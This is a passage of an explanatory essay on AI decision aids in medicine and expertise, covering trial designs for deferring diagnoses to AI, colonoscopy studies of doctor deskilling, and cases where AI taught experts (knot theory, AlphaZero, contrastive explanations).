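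The case for doctors leaving the judgement to AI is currently better supported for narrow image-reading tasks, where a hospital can check the AI's record at each level of confidence. It is weaker for consultations, where the doctor gathers the information the AI uses.

### A trial that could decide

A decisive trial would need real patients, a current model and a diagnosis established later by follow-up or tests that don't depend on the AI's answer. Hospitals would randomly assign cases to an expert working alone, an expert using the best interface from earlier testing, or a deferral rule fixed in advance. The model would also record an answer for every patient, so researchers could measure its accuracy on its own without leaving any patient's care to it alone.

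Researchers have to run the deferral group rather than calculate its results from the other groups. Agarwal and colleagues point out that experts may change their expectations when they know how the system selects their cases. A radiologist who receives only cases that the AI found difficult might become more careful, or might diagnose disease too often. For safety, another expert could check the AI's decisions in the deferral group before anyone acted on them, and researchers would score the AI's original decisions.

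The main outcome should be harm from errors, with weights for missed and unnecessary diagnoses agreed beforehand, and expert time should be a second outcome. Researchers would report both at each level of the AI's confidence. If experts using the best interface did better than the AI even in cases where it was confident, they should stay involved in those cases. They should leave those cases to the AI if they did worse on them and the deferral rule caused less harm overall.

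Such a trial would become harder to run as models improve. If a model is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the expert would get half of those right, a trial of 10,000 patients would include only about 100 cases where the expert could correct the model's error. Hospitals would also need to repeat the comparison with each major new model, using the same interface and mix of cases, to see whether the expert's contribution was shrinking.

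## What repeated use does to expert skill

Most experiments have tested people in only one or a few sessions, which is too short to show whether an aid gradually weakens the judgement they need to catch its errors. Overall accuracy figures could hide such a decline. Suppose a program gets 900 of 1,000 diagnoses right, and a doctor corrects 40 of its 100 errors without spoiling any right answers, for a total of 940. Some years later, a better version gets 950 right, but the doctor is out of practice and corrects only 10 of its 50 errors. The hospital sees an improvement because the total has risen to 960, but the doctor now corrects 20 percent of the program's errors instead of 40 percent. She will be less able to help patients if the program fails or handles their cases badly.

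### Lost practice and lost feedback

Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after working with an aid. Expert intuition depends on long practice with quick, clear feedback, and an oracle-style aid can reduce both. A doctor who sees the program's verdict first gets less practice at finding the cues herself. She may also learn less from the outcome. If she judged a skin lesion malignant and the biopsy shows that it was benign, she learns that a cue misled her. If she accepted the program's verdict of "benign" without judging the lesion herself, she learns that the program was right, but not what she would have concluded alone.

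An aid can also give experts feedback. A doctor who overlooks a growth in the bowel usually never finds out, but software that draws a box around it shows her the mistake immediately. She learns most from the box if she was already searching on her own. Making experts judge before seeing the aid's output might therefore preserve their skill even where it does not improve their accuracy on the current case.

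Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes two studies from outside medicine. In one, accountants lost access to an automated system they had used for more than a decade, and by then they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In the other, a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group then averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the task, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The trial shows that engineers who used AI learned less from a new task, but not that they lost existing skills.

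### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after its introduction

The best-known evidence about experienced doctors comes from colonoscopy. Its standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the day, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

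The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so any loss seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

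The decline may have causes other than lost skill. Around the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have caused the decline. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by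 chance.

Detection was also lower than expected on days with AI. In 20 randomised trials, similar software raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Added to the original 28.4 percent, that would give about 36 percent, but the Polish doctors detected adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with AI. A change in patients or working conditions could explain the lower detection on both kinds of day, as could doctors searching less carefully whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because regular use of it had already made the doctors in those trials worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

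### Two studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study, but the Norwegian study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

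| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23 percent or a rise to about 31 percent, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. These doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, and they may have relied on it too little for it to weaken their skill much. The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their overall rate was also higher after AI was removed than before it was introduced, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. The whole group also gained experience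 during the study, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) also measured unaided performance while AI was in use, and found no decline. For three years, one Japanese centre had the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and three years of ordinary learning could have offset a loss of skill.

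Given these studies, the Polish result is a reason for concern but not an established effect. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort when a tool takes over part of a task. For instance, they might focus less on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This could be harmless, or even useful, as long as doctors can still manage when the tool is missing or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

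### Tools that change how people think

Switching the AI off preserves skill by limiting how much experts use it. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, describe how using AI could instead build skill. They contrast cognitive outsourcing, in which a person asks an oracle for an answer, with cognitive transformation, in which a tool gives people new ways to represent a problem. Algebra and maps did this long before computers. Physicists were baffled when Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions in 1948, but later learned to reason with them. If experts could absorb a machine's discoveries in the same way, repeated use would strengthen their judgement, and they would keep what they had learned when the machine was off.

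"Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" uses a font design tool as its main example. An image of a letter has 4,096 pixels, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learns to describe it with 40 numbers. To make a bolding tool, developers average these numbers across a set of bold fonts, then subtract the average for a set of ordinary fonts. Adding some of this difference to the numbers for any letter makes the letter bolder. A crude program would thicken every line and fill the hole in a capital A. The network keeps the hole open by lowering the crossbar, as professional designers do to keep the letter legible. A novice who experiments with the tool might notice this and start thinking about the space inside letters.

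Carter and Nielsen do not test whether users learn such principles, and they acknowledge that the principles are only implicit in the model. A novice could instead move a slider and accept the result, using the tool as an oracle for bold letters. People could also absorb a model's mistakes. In some models of faces, adding a smile made a face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures.

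### A conjecture about knots

Mathematicians have learned something new by studying what a model used to make its predictions. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) studied knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, while another, the signature, comes from a different branch of knot theory. Two topologists on the team, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, wanted to know whether the two kinds were related.

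The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and it was right about 78 percent of the time. That suggested a relationship but did not say what it was. The researchers then measured how sensitive the predictions were to each input, and three numbers stood out. Two of these make up a complex number μ, and the third is a length λ, both describing the geometry close to the knot. The topologists combined them into one quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that for every knot K of the type they were studying,

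|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The conjecture held in large sets of examples, but the topologists then constructed knots that broke it. They went on to prove a corrected version that also involves the injectivity radius, a measure of how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

Feature attribution was useful because it showed which inputs mattered, which gave the topologists an idea they could test and correct. The network's answers had little value in themselves, because mathematicians can already calculate signatures. The topologists did not have to trust the network, since the proof does not depend on it. This is a more promising role for feature attribution than catching errors in individual predictions, where the evidence that explanations help is mixed.

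The case is limited evidence about skill. The result was a theorem, and nobody measured whether the two topologists' intuition had improved. They were already leading experts, and the paper reports a success but not how often similar attempts fail. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Ernest Davis (2021) also argues that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

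### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

A study of chess players came closer to measuring what experts learned. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that human players have not. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to such ideas. They kept only those that were uncommon in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions.

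Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging, because the players had to apply what they had seen to new positions without AlphaZero's help. But each stage had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct move. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The players may have learned the ideas, or just that the right answer in this test was usually a surprising move. The study did not test whether they remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

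Chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well because a grandmaster can explore what follows from a move, and AlphaZero plays better than any human. A doctor who studied a diagnostic program's unusual choices would have fewer ways to tell a discovery from a mistake.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

A decision aid used every day could teach its users by explaining how its answer differs from the one they probably have in mind. Suppose a trainee is likely to diagnose a melanoma because a lesion has an irregular edge, but the software identifies it as a harmless keratosis. An ordinary explanation would list the features of a keratosis, while a contrastive one would point out that keratoses can have irregular edges too, and that the lesion's waxy surface makes a keratosis more likely. The contrastive explanation would correct the trainee's reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

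Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested an AI decision aid on 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The aid predicted the choice a person would probably make and explained why the AI's choice was better. People who saw these explanations improved their own decision-making more than people who saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice, and they were no less accurate while using the AI.

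The experiment matters because it measured independent skill as well as performance with the aid. It also suggests that an aid can teach people without making them record an answer first, a requirement the veterinary radiologists found unhelpful. But it tested short-term learning, and the participants were not specialists with years of practice. Experts' mistakes may be harder to predict than beginners', and an explanation that corrects a mistake the expert was not making would waste her time.

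### Missing long-term measurements

In the most important missing experiment, researchers would randomly assign experts to work with or without an aid for several years and test both groups unaided at regular intervals. They should also test the experts some time after the aid is removed, to distinguish a temporary change of habit from a lasting loss, and record how long any lost skill takes to return. A colonoscopy trial, for example, would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 25 percent. It would need more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

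Experts may also become worse at catching an aid's errors even if their unaided accuracy does not decline. After years of mostly correct suggestions, a radiologist might follow wrong ones more often while still reading scans well alone. Researchers could measure this by testing experts each year on simulated cases that contain a similar set of aid errors. Counting the errors experts catch in ordinary work would be misleading, because an improved aid may make only the errors that are hardest to catch.

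Trainees need separate studies because they may never develop the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials totalling 3,158 patients. The trials show that less experienced doctors find more adenomas with AI, but the review's priority for future research is how these doctors later perform without it.

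None of these studies compares the long-term effects of different kinds of aid, which is the largest gap for designers. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to an oracle-style aid, one that makes them give their own judgement first, one that gives evidence for and against their hypotheses, or one that gives contrastive explanations. Testing the trainees without the aid after a year would show whether the designs that make people think more also leave them with more skill.
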